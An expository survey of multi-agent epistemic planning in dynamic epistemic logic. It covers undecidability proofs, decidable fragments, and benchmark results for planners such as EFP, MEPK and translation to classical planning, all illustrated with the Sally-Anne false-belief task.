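If a plan exists, a simple program can eventually find it by trying every single action, then every sequence of two, then of three, and so on. If no plan exists, the program needs a way to determine that it can stop. A yes-or-no problem is decidable if some program always finishes with the right answer, and undecidable otherwise. In planning with dynamic epistemic logic (DEL), the problem of whether a plan exists is undecidable, so every correct planner will search forever on some tasks that have no plan.

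### Beliefs without a last level

A classical planning problem with $n$ facts has at most $2^n$ states, so a program that records the states it has visited will eventually have visited every reachable one. The search is also finite for a single agent who is unsure of the facts, because the planner has to consider only the non-empty sets of possible states. Two facts give four possible states and 15 such sets.

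With two agents, the planner also has to represent what Sally thinks Anne knows, what Anne thinks about that, and so on, with no last level. *DEL-based Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Charrier and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two generals who communicate by messenger. After the first delivery, general $b$ knows that $a$ will attack. After the second, $a$ knows that $b$ knows, and after the third, $b$ knows that $a$ knows that $b$ knows. Each delivery produces a new state, but the generals never reach common knowledge of the attack, so a planner with that goal would send the messenger back and forth forever.

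Epistemic planning is undecidable in general because sequences of epistemic actions can carry out any computation. Having infinitely many states is not enough to make a problem undecidable. For example, we can prove that the generals will fail, and a program could use the same proof.

### A computer made of beliefs

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will halt. Bolander and Andersen (2011) used this result to prove that plan existence is undecidable. They translated any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, into a planning task with three agents. The epistemic state stores the tape, each action performs one step of the machine, and the goal is that the machine has halted. A plan then exists exactly when the machine halts, so a planner that could always tell whether a plan exists could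 also tell whether any Turing machine halts, which Turing proved impossible.

Lê Cong, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber simplified the proof in 2018, and Bolander and colleagues sketch the simpler version. The proof simulates a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold a symbol. At every step, each cell's new symbol depends on its old one and those of its two neighbours. In the automaton called Rule 110, for example, a cell becomes 1 if it or its right neighbour was 1, unless the cell and both its neighbours were all 1. Some cellular automata can simulate every Turing machine.

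The proof represents each cell in the row as a world, and the facts true in that world encode the cell's symbol. If the two agents are Anne and Sally, Anne cannot tell the actual world from its right neighbour, Sally cannot tell that neighbour from the next world to the right, and the agents keep alternating along the row. The worlds to the left follow the same pattern, starting with Sally. To refer to the symbol three cells to the right, we have to say that Anne considers it possible that Sally considers it possible that Anne considers that symbol possible.

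A single action computes one step for all the cells. Its postconditions mention beliefs, so whether a fact becomes true in a world can depend on what Anne and Sally consider possible there, which includes the two neighbouring worlds. An extra fact, true in every second world, distinguishes each world from its neighbours. The action also adds two worlds at each end, so the row is always long enough. Two other actions shift all the symbols left or right to bring the pattern that signals halting to the actual world, where the goal formula can test for it.

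The construction uses only two agents, six facts and three actions, and all arrows satisfy S5. The actions and the goal are the same for every computation, and only the starting state differs. So even for this one small, fixed set of actions, no planner can always determine whether a goal is reachable.

### Planning without changes of fact

Both proofs rely on actions that change facts, since the machine has to write symbols. Aucher and Bolander (2013), in *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning*, proved that plan existence stays undecidable even when actions can change only what agents believe. They simulated a two-counter machine, which has a numbered list of instructions and two counters. An instruction can add one to a counter, jump to another instruction, or subtract one from a counter, but if that counter is at zero, the machine jumps instead. No program can determine for every one of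 these machines, either, whether it halts.

The epistemic state stores the two counters and the number of the current instruction as the lengths of three chains of worlds. The event model adds one to a number by having two events that can happen in the second-to-last world of its chain, so product update makes two copies of that world. It subtracts one by having no event that can happen in the last world, so that world disappears and the one before it becomes the new end. With two agents and S5 arrows, each link of a chain is a group of three worlds instead of one.

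Planning for a single agent is decidable if the agent always knows what it believes and what it does not. Its beliefs about its own beliefs then add no information, so there are only finitely many different states.

The remaining option was to simplify the preconditions. The modal depth of a formula is the number of nested belief operators, so $t$ has depth 0, $B_S\,t$ has depth 1 and $B_A B_S\,t$ has depth 2. Charrier, Maubert and Schwarzentruber showed in 2016 that preconditions of depth 2 are enough for undecidability, even if no action changes any facts. Depth 1 remained an open question until *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) proved that it is also enough. This result holds for two or more agents, whether the arrows must satisfy the S5 conditions or none.

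The proof uses a puzzle that Emil Post showed to be undecidable. We have several kinds of domino, with as many copies of each as we like, and each has one string of 0s and 1s on its top half and another on its bottom half. Can we lay dominoes in a row so that the top and the bottom read the same? Suppose there are three kinds:

| Domino | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 10 | 00 |
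| 3 | 011 | 11 |

The row 1, 3, 2, 3 is a solution, because both halves read 101110011. Some sets of dominoes have no solution, and no program can always tell which ones.

Achilleos represents the row as two branches of worlds that start from the actual world, one for the top string and one for the bottom. A plan has two stages. In the first, each kind of domino has an action that adds its strings to the ends of the branches. No action may change a fact, so the new worlds are copies of spare worlds in the state, labelled 0 and 1. Another action then permanently ends the first stage. In the second stage, each action removes a 0 from the end of both branches, or a 1 from both. If the two ends do not match, the action leaves a permanent mark of failure. The goal is for both branches to be empty with no such mark. In the simplest version of the construction, the row above gives a plan of 14 actions: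 four that add dominoes, one that ends the first stage and nine that remove symbols.

We now know which combinations are decidable:

| Preconditions mention | No action changes a fact | New facts depend only on old facts | New facts depend on beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| only facts | decidable | decidable | undecidable |
| beliefs (depth 1) | undecidable (Achilleos) | undecidable (Bolander and Andersen) | undecidable |
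| beliefs about beliefs (depth 2) | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

The table covers whole classes of tasks, and a task in an undecidable class may still be easy. For example, if Anne and Sally can only move objects in secret, no state needs more than four worlds, so a planner can search all the states.

### Actions whose conditions mention only facts

Anne's secret transfer belongs to a decidable class because both of its events can happen in any situation and its effect on the marble does not depend on anyone's beliefs. The three events needed for the story where Sally watches through a window also belong to this class, since their preconditions depend only on who sees whom. The generals' messages do too, even though they lead to infinitely many states.

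The problem is decidable because finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states, can check histories and plans. A history is a starting world followed by a list of events. Whether the next event can happen depends only on the current facts, and there are finitely many combinations of facts, so an automaton can check whether a history is possible by reading it from left to right. A second automaton can read two histories side by side and check whether Sally can tell them apart. A program can combine automata like these into one that accepts exactly the plans that reach the goal, so if it accepts nothing, there is no plan.

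The known algorithms are extremely slow in the worst case. Their running time is non-elementary, which means that no tower of exponentials of fixed height, such as $2^{2^{2^n}}$, bounds it, where $n$ is the size of the task.

The restriction also excludes ordinary actions. If Sally will open the box only when she believes that the marble is in it, the action has a precondition of depth 1, as does a statement such as "I don't know where the marble is." Bolander and colleagues proved that adding just public announcements of depth 1 to this decidable class makes plan existence undecidable.

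If, in addition, no action changes a fact, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, although the time may grow exponentially. PSPACE-complete problems, which include classical planning, are among the hardest in the class. The restriction makes planning easier because the order of the actions no longer matters, and repeating an action beyond a certain number of times makes no difference to the goal. The planner only has to work out how often to use each action. However, nobody can move the marble under this restriction, so false beliefs can arise from secrets and lies but not from a hidden transfer.

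### States that cannot grow

A planner can also exclude actions that make the state larger. An action is separable if no two of its events can happen in the same world. Each old world produces at most one new world, so the state never grows, however deeply nested the preconditions are. Plan existence is PSPACE-complete for separable actions, and NP-complete if those actions also change no facts.

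Bolander and colleagues give a puzzle of this kind. Anne gets an even number and Bill an odd one, both between 0 and 6. They know the numbers are consecutive, and they can only announce "I know your number" or "I don't know your number". Suppose Anne has 2 and Bill has 1. Anne announces that she does not know Bill's number. This rules out 0 and 6, since with either one she would have known it. Bill, who knew she had 0 or 2, now knows she has 2 and announces that he knows her number. If he had 3, he would still be unsure, so Anne can work out that he has 1.

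If the highest number is 2 instead of 6, there is no plan. Anne knows from the start that Bill has 1, and Bill cannot tell whether she has 0 or 2. The only true announcements are that she knows his number and that he does not know hers. Neither rules out a possible world, so a planner can stop immediately.

Anne's transfer of the marble is not separable, because "transfer" and "nothing happens" can both happen in the same world. No separable action can replace it. There is only one world before the transfer, and a separable action leaves at most one. If Sally considers that world possible, all her beliefs are true. If she considers no world possible, she believes everything, including contradictions. She needs a second world to have a false belief and still be consistent. If Sally instead starts out not knowing where the marble is, there are already two worlds, so Anne can give her a false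 belief with a separable action, such as a lie.

Engesser and colleagues note that the useful PSPACE-complete fragments of DEL planning usually forbid actions that increase an agent's uncertainty, which rules out most of the false-belief tasks in psychology. An oblivious Sally holds a false belief without becoming unsure, but the state must still grow to represent that belief, just as it must to represent a suspicious Sally's uncertainty.

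Limiting the length of the plan avoids this problem. Deciding whether there is a plan of at most, say, twenty actions is PSPACE-complete for every kind of event model, including Anne's transfer. But if no such plan exists, there may still be a longer one.

### Knowledge that commutes

Burigana and colleagues place no limit on the form of the actions. They add an axiom about what agents know of one another to the logic S5:

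$$K_i K_j\,\varphi \to K_j K_i\,\varphi$$

Suppose that whenever Anne knows that Sally knows where the marble is, Sally also knows that Anne knows where it is. Then a chain of knowledge never has to mention the same agent twice. For example, $K_A K_S K_A\,p$ is equivalent to $K_A K_S\,p$, because we can swap the last two operators and merge the two that belong to Anne. This limits the size of a state, so plan existence is decidable. With two agents, common knowledge of $p$ is equivalent to $K_A K_S\,p$.

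The axiom suits groups that cooperate openly, where everyone can see what the others do and hear what they say. It does not suit the generals, because after the first delivery $b$ knows that $a$ knows about the attack, but $a$ does not know that $b$ knows, since the enemy may have caught the messenger. Every state a plan passes through must satisfy the axiom, so this planner has to reject the first message.

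One weaker axiom lets agents be swapped only in chains of knowledge of a fixed length, and plan existence remains decidable. Another lets them be swapped only in repeated alternations, such as "Anne knows that Sally knows that Anne knows that Sally knows". Under this axiom, plan existence is decidable for two agents but undecidable for three or more. These are all logics of knowledge, so they can represent Sally not knowing something but not Sally holding a false belief.

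### Agents with a limited theory of mind

*Decidable Multi-agent Epistemic Planning* (Feng and Lakemeyer, 2026) allows false beliefs but limits how deeply agents can reason about each other. It uses a version of the situation calculus in which every agent has its own theory of how actions work. The theory specifies when each action is possible, what it changes and which actions the agent cannot tell apart. It also contains the theories the agent attributes to others, which are always one level simpler, so an agent of order 2 attributes theories of order 1 to others, and an agent of order 0 attributes none.

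The Sally-Anne task shows the difference between two orders. The question for a child is whether Sally will look in the box after Anne has moved the marble:

- The child of order 0 believes that Sally can look for the marble in the box whenever it is there. After the move it is there, so the child says yes.
- The child of order 1 believes that Sally will look in the box only if she believes that the marble is in it. This child also attributes to Sally a theory in which she cannot notice the move and takes it for "nothing happens".

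A program finds the second child's answer by regression, as in Kelly and Pearce's account. It replaces the question "After the move, does Sally believe that the marble is in the box?" with "Before the move, does Sally believe that the marble is in the box?" She does not, so the child says no.

Because theories become simpler at each level, regression never produces a formula deeper than the order of the theories. With finitely many facts, there are only finitely many non-equivalent formulas up to a given depth. The planner can therefore search backwards from the goal. For each action, it computes what must be true beforehand for the goal to hold afterwards, and it drops the result if it is equivalent to a formula it already has. Eventually it either finds a shortest plan or finds no new formulas and can stop.

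The approach can represent hidden moves, lies, misread observations and actions with uncertain outcomes. It also accepts an incomplete description of the starting state, but the plan must then work in every state that fits the description. But the approach cannot represent common knowledge or unlimited nesting. Two agents of the same order also cannot fully understand each other, since each must attribute a simpler theory to the other.

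Feng and Lakemeyer's logic does not require beliefs to be consistent. If Sally is wrong about where the marble is and then sees it in the box, their sensing action leaves her with no possibilities, so she believes everything. The same happens with ordinary event models. Decidability does not make the search fast. Two facts give 16 logically different formulas without belief operators, and the number grows exponentially with each level of nested belief. Feng and Lakemeyer have not yet built a planner.

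### False beliefs at the cost of classical planning

The lists of true and mere beliefs that Engesser and colleagues use allow both hidden moves and corrections, and deciding whether a plan exists for tasks that use them is PSPACE-complete. The proof translates each task into a classical one. A state is a list of statements that are true or false, so the translation treats each statement about beliefs as an ordinary fact. The rule that an unseen move makes Sally's true belief false becomes an ordinary conditional effect. Every classical task is also a task of this kind in which nobody's beliefs matter, so the problem is at least as hard as classical planning.

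The translation works because the lists are short. For each fact and $n$ agents, a list contains

$$1 + 2n + 4n(n-1)$$

statements: the fact itself, two for each agent's belief about it, and four for each ordered pair of agents, which cover what the first believes about the second. For Sally, Anne and one marble that makes 13 statements, and so at most 8,192 states. With ten agents there are 381 statements for each fact.

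The list also needs no extra rules to stay consistent, since every combination of its statements describes a possible situation. If a planner stored "Sally knows $t$" and "Sally knows $\neg t$" as separate facts, both could become true unless the modeller forbade it.

The lists still have the limits described earlier. For instance, they stop at second-order beliefs, and agents can correct a belief only by observing the fact in question. A planner that works within these limits is sure to finish, but each statement added to a list can still double the number of states it has to search.

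## How working planners search, and how far they get

When Fang and Lin reviewed the field in *Pruning with Belief Traps in Multi-agent Epistemic Planning* (2025), nobody had yet built a planner on the lists of true and mere beliefs, but planners that turn beliefs into ordinary facts had existed for ten years. Other planners work directly on epistemic states or on formulas that describe them.

### Beliefs as ordinary facts

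Muise, Belle and colleagues wrote a program that translates an epistemic planning task into a classical one (*Planning Over Multi-Agent Epistemic States*, 2015), and later developed it further (*Efficient Multi-agent Epistemic Planning*, 2021). The modeller describes the actions, starting beliefs and goal in a variant of PDDL, the standard input language of classical planners. An off-the-shelf classical planner then searches the translated task and returns a plan.

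The program plans from the viewpoint of one agent, and its list of facts contains what this agent believes. In our story the planning agent is Anne. Two restrictions keep the list manageable:

- Each statement is a fact or its negation, preceded by a chain of "agent $i$ believes" and "agent $i$ considers it possible" up to a fixed depth.
- No statement contains "or". The list can say that Sally believes the marble is in the box, but not that she believes it is in the box or the drawer.

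The program can work out the consequences of each statement separately, before the search begins, because its statements don't contain "or". Two consistent statements without "or" never imply anything together that neither implies alone. Allowing "or" would change this. For example, "it is in the box or the drawer" and "it is not in the box" together imply that it is in the drawer.

The price is the number of statements. If the planner tracks the beliefs of $n$ agents up to depth $d$, each fact needs

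$$2\,\big(1 + 2n + (2n)^2 + \dots + (2n)^d\big)$$

of them. A planner that tracks both Sally and Anne to depth 2 needs 42 statements for one marble, against 13 in the lists of Engesser and colleagues.

### Anne's transfer as a classical action

Let $t$ again stand for "the marble is in the basket", so $\neg t$ means it is in the box. The formula $\hat{B}_S\,t$ means "Sally considers it possible that the marble is in the basket". At depth 1, Anne's list can contain $t$, $\neg t$, $B_S\,t$, $B_S\,\neg t$, $\hat{B}_S\,t$ and $\hat{B}_S\,\neg t$.

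The modeller writes only that the transfer makes $t$ false and that Sally is aware of it if she is in the room. The program adds the other effects by general rules:

- An action that adds a statement also adds everything that follows from it, and removes everything that contradicts it.
- An agent who is aware of the action comes to believe its effects.
- If the planning agent is not sure whether an effect takes place, the program removes the statements that the effect would make false.

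For the transfer, the rules give these effects:

| What Anne believes about Sally | Statements added | Statements removed |
|---|---|---|
| (in every case) | $\neg t$ | $t$ |
| Sally is in the room | $B_S\,\neg t$, $\hat{B}_S\,\neg t$ | $B_S\,t$, $\hat{B}_S\,t$ |
| Sally may or may not be in the room | none | $B_S\,t$, $\hat{B}_S\,t$ |
| Sally is out | none | none |

Strictly, the condition is that Sally believes she is in the room, as far as Anne can tell.

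Suppose the goal is $\neg t \land B_S\,t$. If Anne moves the marble while Sally is still there, the action removes $B_S\,t$ and the goal fails. If Sally goes out first, moving the marble changes no statement about Sally, and the goal holds after two steps. The classical planner needs no special treatment of hidden actions, because the translation already represents Sally's not noticing as the absence of an effect.

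However, the planner chooses actions for every agent, so it can put "Sally goes out" into the plan as if Anne could order it. A modeller who finds this unrealistic has to replace the action with one of Anne's own, such as asking Sally to fetch something.

The same rules also handle the story in which Sally secretly watches through the window. The planning agent now has to be an outside observer who tracks both women to depth 2. Applying the awareness rule twice produces an effect that adds $B_A B_S\,\neg t$ if Anne believes Sally is watching. Anne believes Sally is not watching, so $B_A B_S\,t$ stays on the list. Sally is aware of the move and comes to believe $\neg t$.

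When Sally later opens the box, the action adds $B_S\,\neg t$ and removes $B_S\,t$ in the same step, so she does not end up with contradictory beliefs, which would imply that she believes everything.

Anne can also use the list to reason as Sally. The program keeps the statements that begin with "Sally believes", removes those words, and does the same with the effects of actions. After the transfer, this leaves $t$, so a plan to fetch the marble starts at the basket.

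### How far the translation gets

Muise and colleagues tested the program on two problems that many later papers reuse. In Corridor, agents walk between rooms in a row, and when one speaks, everyone in the same room or a neighboring one hears. In Grapevine, each agent has a secret, and when an agent shares a secret, only those in the same room hear it. A typical goal is for some agents to learn a secret while others do not, or for one agent to be wrong about what another believes.

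In the 2015 tests, a Corridor problem with three agents and depth 3 had 2,590 statements and took 38.8 seconds, nearly all for the translation. In 2021, a problem of the same size had 558 statements and took 0.8 seconds, although agents in the new version could also lie. One improvement was to treat some facts, such as the layout of the rooms, as always known to everyone, so those facts need no statements about beliefs.

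The 2021 Grapevine had three rooms and allowed lies, and an agent who already had an opinion about a secret kept it. Muise and colleagues compared their program with EFP 2.0, which searches over worlds and arrows. In this table all problems have four agents, times are in seconds, and the limit was one hour. The last column is for a version from which they had removed irrelevant facts by hand:

| Goals | Depth | Steps in the plan | Translation | EFP 2.0 | EFP 2.0, simplified problem |
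|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.46 | 39 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 0.47 | 2,698 | 100 |
| 8 | 1 | 12 | 0.46 | over 3,600 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 9.3 | 48 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 2 | 7 | 9.3 | 3,413 | 14 |
| 8 | 2 | 27 | 9.8 | over 3,600 | – |

Going from depth 1 to depth 2 multiplies the translation's time by about twenty but makes little difference to EFP 2.0 on the full problems. Longer plans slow EFP 2.0 drastically but hardly affect the translation. For short plans on a simplified problem, EFP 2.0 was ten times faster than the translation at depth 2.

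EFP 2.0 ran out of memory with eight agents. The translation still solved a problem with eight agents, eight goals and depth 2, finding a 17-step plan in just under ten minutes. It reached its limit in Corridor with five agents at depth 5, where generating the problem's 222,262 statements took half an hour and the classical planner then ran out of memory. Muise and colleagues consider this limit tolerable because most of the uses they have found need only depth 1 or 2.

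The program also gets faster when others improve the classical planner it uses. On the Grapevine problem with four agents, eight goals and depth 2, a newer version of the planner cut search time from 216 seconds to 2.4.

Researchers still translate goals about knowledge into classical ones. *EnactToM* (2026), a set of household tasks that test theory of mind in AI agents, does this to check that each task has a solution. In one task, a bowl must end up on a table, and agent 0 must know that agent 1 knows it is there. The translation creates a fact for each piece of knowledge and an action that lets agent 1 inform agent 0. It includes two copies of this action because the agents may send only two messages.

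### Searching over epistemic states

The EFP planners take descriptions in the action language mA∗, in which the modeller states who observes each action. They store each state as worlds and arrows. For a hidden transfer, the planner infers from the modeller's statements that Sally is oblivious, updates the state, and merges duplicate worlds. It outputs a sequence of actions.

The simplest way to choose what to try next is breadth-first search, which tries plans in order of length. Suppose that Sally can go out and come back and Anne can move the marble from either container to the other. The goal is again that the marble is in the box and Sally believes it is in the basket. The search goes as follows:

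1. From the starting state, the planner computes the results of "Sally goes out" and "Anne moves the marble". Neither meets the goal, since in the second case Sally sees the move.
2. It continues from the state where Sally is out. If she comes back, the result is the starting state, which the planner has already visited and drops. If Anne moves the marble, the goal holds.

With ten actions available at each step, there are a million six-step plans. Planners therefore use a heuristic, a rule that estimates how far a state is from the goal, and explore the states with the lowest estimates first. Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2025), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*, trained a graph neural network to make this estimate. They used this kind of network because it takes a graph as input, and worlds and arrows form a graph.

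The network was trained on small problems that the planner had explored, with each state labeled by its number of steps from the nearest goal state. The planner then ranks states by the network's predicted distance to a goal plus the number of steps already taken. Ranking by the prediction alone reduced the number of solved problems from 75 of 79 to 49.

They tested the method in deep, a new implementation of EFP, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. The figures for states and time are averages over the middle half of the problems that both methods solved:

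| Test problems | Method | Solved | States expanded | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Learned heuristic | 59 of 66 | 64 | 1.0 s |
| All | Breadth-first | 61 of 66 | 242 | 0.9 s |
| Collaboration-and-communication | Learned heuristic | 18 of 18 | 65 | 1.0 s |
| Collaboration-and-communication | Breadth-first | 18 of 18 | 610 | 1.6 s |
| Grapevine | Learned heuristic | 8 of 12 | 157 | 6.5 s |
| Grapevine | Breadth-first | 10 of 12 | 448 | 5.1 s |

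The network cut the search to about a quarter of its size, but the planner was no faster overall and solved two fewer problems. Each prediction takes time, and the program makes them one by one instead of in batches. Briglia and colleagues expect batching to remove most of this delay. The planner did less well in Grapevine because few plans work there, so a small error in the estimate can misdirect the search, and because problems that look alike may need quite different plans.

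A network trained on problems from only two domains and tested on all domains expanded 288 states, compared with 389 for breadth-first search, but took three times as long. In another comparison, it solved 64 of 75 problems, while the best hand-made heuristic for the EFP planners solved 62 and the worst solved 37. The hand-made heuristics succeed on different problems, so a planner could run several in parallel.

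### Adding depth only when a plan needs it

Merging worlds that agree up to a fixed depth makes states smaller, but requires knowing in advance how much depth the rest of the plan will need. Bolander, Burigana and Montali (2024), in *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning*, avoid this by starting low and raising the limit:

1. The planner sets the limit $b$ to the depth of the goal, which is 2 for $B_A B_S\,t$.
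2. After every action it shrinks the state to the smallest one that agrees with it on all formulas up to depth $b$.
3. If this has lost nothing at any depth, the search continues with the full limit. Otherwise, every later action uses up as many levels as its own conditions contain, and the planner abandons a branch when fewer levels remain than the goal needs.
4. If it finds no plan, it raises $b$ by one and tries again.

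Anne's transfer uses up no levels because its conditions mention only facts. An action such as "Sally opens the box if she believes the marble is in it" uses up one. With $b = 2$, if the planner had already discarded deeper beliefs, it could not safely evaluate the goal after such an action until the round with $b = 3$.

The shrinking step can also make a state smaller than the usual test allows. Take a chain of $b+1$ worlds where the same facts hold and the last world has no arrow. The usual test merges none of them, because each has a different number of steps left before the end. But a formula of depth $b$, starting from the first world, cannot reach past the end of the chain, so a single world with a loop gives the same answers, and the new method finds it. The method also gives states that agree up to depth $b$ the same form, so the planner can recognise a state it has visited by a simple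 comparison.

Bolander and colleagues prove that every plan the method returns is correct, and that the method finds a plan if one exists. If none exists, it may keep raising the limit forever, as some searches must when plan existence is undecidable. In the published version, Bolander, Burigana and Montali (2025) report that their planner DAEDALUS, which uses the method, outperformed EFP 2.0 on several benchmarks.

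### Planning for what an agent may find out

A plan has to branch when the best next step depends on what somebody discovers. MEPK, a planner by Wan, Fang and Liu, stores each epistemic state as a formula and returns a tree of actions that branches after every observation.

The modeller writes the effects of an action on beliefs directly. For Anne's transfer they are:

- if Sally is in the room: $\neg t \land B_A\,\neg t \land B_S\,\neg t$
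- if Sally is out: $\neg t \land B_A\,\neg t$

To record what Anne learns about Sally, the modeller has to add formulas such as $B_A B_S\,\neg t$ to the first line. In the second case, the planner changes the parts of the formula that the effect mentions and leaves $B_S\,t$ unchanged.

MEPK updates the formula after a change in the world but revises it after news, so the two can lead to different beliefs. Suppose Sally thinks that either the marble is in the basket and the umbrella is in the hall, or the marble is in the box and the umbrella is elsewhere. If she finds the marble in the box, she concludes that the umbrella isn't in the hall. But if she sees Anne put the marble in the box, she still doesn't know whether the umbrella is in the hall.

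Fang and Lin illustrate the branching with Selective communication, a version of Corridor. There are four rooms in a row. Agent $a$ is in room 1, $b$ in room 2 and $c$ in room 3. Only $a$ can move and speak, and only in room 2 can $a$ find out whether $q$ is true. The goal is that $c$ learns whether $q$ is true and $b$ does not. The plan is:

1. $a$ goes to room 2 and checks $q$.
2. $a$ goes on to room 4.
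3. If $q$ was true, $a$ says so. Otherwise $a$ says that it is false.

If $a$ speaks in room 4, $c$ hears it in room 3 but $b$ does not hear it in room 2. Speaking in room 3 would save a step, but $b$ would hear.

### Belief traps

If $b$ does hear, no later action can make $b$ ignorant again. A planner that doesn't detect this keeps exploring later states even though the goal can no longer be reached. Fang and Lin define a belief trap as a formula that, once true, stays true whatever anyone does. If a trap contradicts the goal, every state where it holds is a dead end.

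A true belief can also be a trap. Suppose the goal is for Sally to have no opinion about where the marble is, and no action makes people forget. Once she has seen where it is, she will always have an opinion, so the goal is unreachable. If the goal is instead for her to believe that it is in the box, there is no trap, because she can open the box.

Before the search, the program looks for dead ends among simple statements about one agent and one fact:

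1. It lists the simple statements that contradict the goal. In the example they include "$b$ believes $q$", "$b$ believes $\neg q$" and "$c$ has no opinion about $q$".
2. It works out where each action leads from each of them. Telling $b$ the opposite leads from "$b$ believes $q$" to "$b$ believes $\neg q$", which is also on the list.
3. It crosses out every statement from which some action leads off the list. Telling $c$ the secret ends $c$'s ignorance, so "$c$ has no opinion" goes.
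4. It repeats the third step until nothing changes. Whatever remains is a dead end.

A second test covers more complex beliefs. A belief is a trap if every effect that could reverse it has a condition that fails as soon as the agent holds the belief. For example, in a gossip problem where agents accept a secret only if they have no opinion about it, an agent always keeps believing the first version it hears.

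Some traps help the search. If the goal requires $c$ to learn the secret, the planner gives priority to states where $c$ has learned it, since $c$ cannot lose that knowledge. It still explores other states, because $a$ may have told $c$ while $b$ was listening.

The following times come from Fang and Lin's tests of MEPK with breadth-first search, which ran for up to two hours. The number of states that the planner expanded is in brackets:

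| Problem | Version of 2021 | With the improvements of 2024 | With belief traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective communication, largest | over 2 h | 793 s (2,617) | 11 s (184) |
| Grapevine, 4 rooms, depth 3 | 797 s (12,315) | 349 s (8,472) | 2 s (127) |
| Grapevine, 5 rooms, depth 3 | over 2 h | 3,135 s (13,234) | 14 s (232) |
| Finding the truth, 8 rooms | over 2 h | 10 s (157) | 11 s (157) |

In Finding the truth, two agents start with false beliefs about where two boxes are and go from room to room to correct them. Every belief is reversible, so the planner finds no traps and gains nothing. Traps are therefore most useful for goals about secrets, where a leak can't be undone, and least useful for correcting false beliefs like Sally's.

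The gain has two other limits. Favouring some states over others no longer guarantees the shortest plan, so the plan for the Grapevine with five rooms grew from 9 actions and outcomes to 14. And in one gossip problem, adding traps to a heuristic search slowed it from 77 seconds to 1,095. Over 20 larger Grapevine problems, however, adding traps to the same search cut the average time from 6,648 seconds to 604.

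### Why the planners are hard to compare

These figures do not show which planner is best, because the research groups used different machines and time limits, and the "Grapevine" problem differs between papers. It has two rooms in Muise and colleagues' first tests, three in their later ones, and four or five in Fang and Lin's. The rules on lying and changing one's mind also vary.

The planners also accept different kinds of task:

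| | Translation to classical planning | EFP | MEPK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | a variant of PDDL | mA∗ | the effects on each agent's beliefs |
| Stored state | a list of statements | worlds and arrows | a formula |
| Can an agent believe "box or drawer"? | no | yes | yes |
| Depth of nested belief | fixed in advance | no fixed limit | no fixed limit |
| Output | a sequence, or since 2021 also a branching plan | a sequence | a branching plan |

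A modeller therefore has to rewrite a problem for each planner, and some problems cannot be rewritten. Muise and colleagues could run EFP 2.0 on Grapevine but not on their other domains. They also mention an earlier translation by Kominis and Geffner, which allows "or" but cannot represent a hidden transfer because it assumes that every agent knows the effects of every action.

### A common language

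Burigana and Fabiano (2026), in *The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language*, propose a single input language for epistemic planners, EPDDL. It looks like PDDL, but its meaning comes from dynamic epistemic logic. A PDDL description consists of a domain, which defines the actions, and a problem, which gives the starting state and the goal. EPDDL adds libraries of action types, such as public announcements, private changes of fact, and sensing that others partly observe.

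In EPDDL, Anne's transfer would be a private change of fact. The library defines how such an action affects insiders and outsiders, so the domain only has to specify that Anne moves the marble and who is watching. Every other story with hidden moves can use the same library. The library also defines a class of tasks, so if two planners both support public announcements but only one supports private changes, researchers can compare them on problems that use only announcements.

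Burigana and Fabiano wrote the guideline for the first epistemic track of the International Planning Competition, which took place in Dublin in the summer of 2026. Under the rules of the International Epistemic Planning Competition, competitors submit their source code, which the organisers run on problems the competitors have not seen. The number of correct solutions counts most, then the range of problems a planner can handle, and then time and memory. A program called plank translates EPDDL into a simple data format for the planners and checks whether their plans work. DEPTH, a planner by Halim Djerroud that searches epistemic states with a heuristic, came second, as his laboratory, LISV, reports in *DEPTH récompensé lors de la première International Epistemic Planning Competition (IEPC 2026)* (2026).

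Some differences between planners remain in the contest. Competitors must return a plan as a list of action names, so they cannot submit a tree like MEPK's. Planners that do not use dynamic epistemic logic may enter, but the contest checks every plan by that logic's rules. Suppose the goal is for Sally to believe that the marble is in the box and to stop believing that it is in the basket. The translation of Muise and colleagues gives the plan "Sally opens the box". Under ordinary product update, Sally would then believe everything, including that the marble is in the basket, so the plan would fail.

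## Plans that prevent, correct or create false beliefs

Once a planner can compute what Sally will believe, her beliefs can be part of the goal. Anne may want Sally to stay right about where the marble is, to learn of a mistake in time, or to stay mistaken. *Epistemic Planning* (Baral, Bolander and colleagues, 2017), a research seminar report, lists several kinds of applications, including robots that help disabled or elderly people, security systems that must reason about an adversary, and groups that cooperate while leaving outsiders ignorant or misinformed.

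### Three goals about Sally

Suppose that Sally has put the marble in the basket and gone out, and that Anne wants it in the box. Both containers have lids, so Sally learns nothing about the marble just by coming back. Let $p$ stand for "Sally is in the room" and $r$ for "Sally has opened the basket". Sally is in error, written $E$, when

$$E = (x \land B_S\,t) \lor (t \land B_S\,x).$$

The planner can choose among Anne's actions (moving the marble from either container to the other, telling Sally where it is) and Sally's (coming back, opening the basket). Three goals then lead to three short plans:

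| Aim | State at the start | Goal | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent the error | $t \land B_S\,t$, Sally out | $x$ at the end, and $E$ at no step | Sally comes back, Anne moves the marble |
| Correct it in time | $x \land B_S\,t$, Sally out | $x \land B_S\,x \land \neg B_S\,t \land \neg r$ | Anne tells Sally |
| Keep it | $t \land B_S\,t$, Sally out | $x \land B_S\,t \land p$ | Anne moves the marble, Sally comes back |

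To prevent the error, Anne has to wait until Sally comes back before moving the marble. If she moves it at once, $E$ holds, and the planner discards that state. If she waits, Sally sees her move it from the basket, so $x \land B_S\,x$ holds, and Sally's belief about where the marble is stays true throughout.

An ordinary goal describes only the final state, so it would accept a plan in which Anne moves the marble and phones Sally a minute later, leaving Sally with a false belief for that minute. To exclude this plan, the planner must check $E$ after every action. $E$ rules out false beliefs but allows uncertainty. If Anne warned Sally beforehand that she might move the marble, Sally would be unsure where it was, and Anne could move it without waiting.

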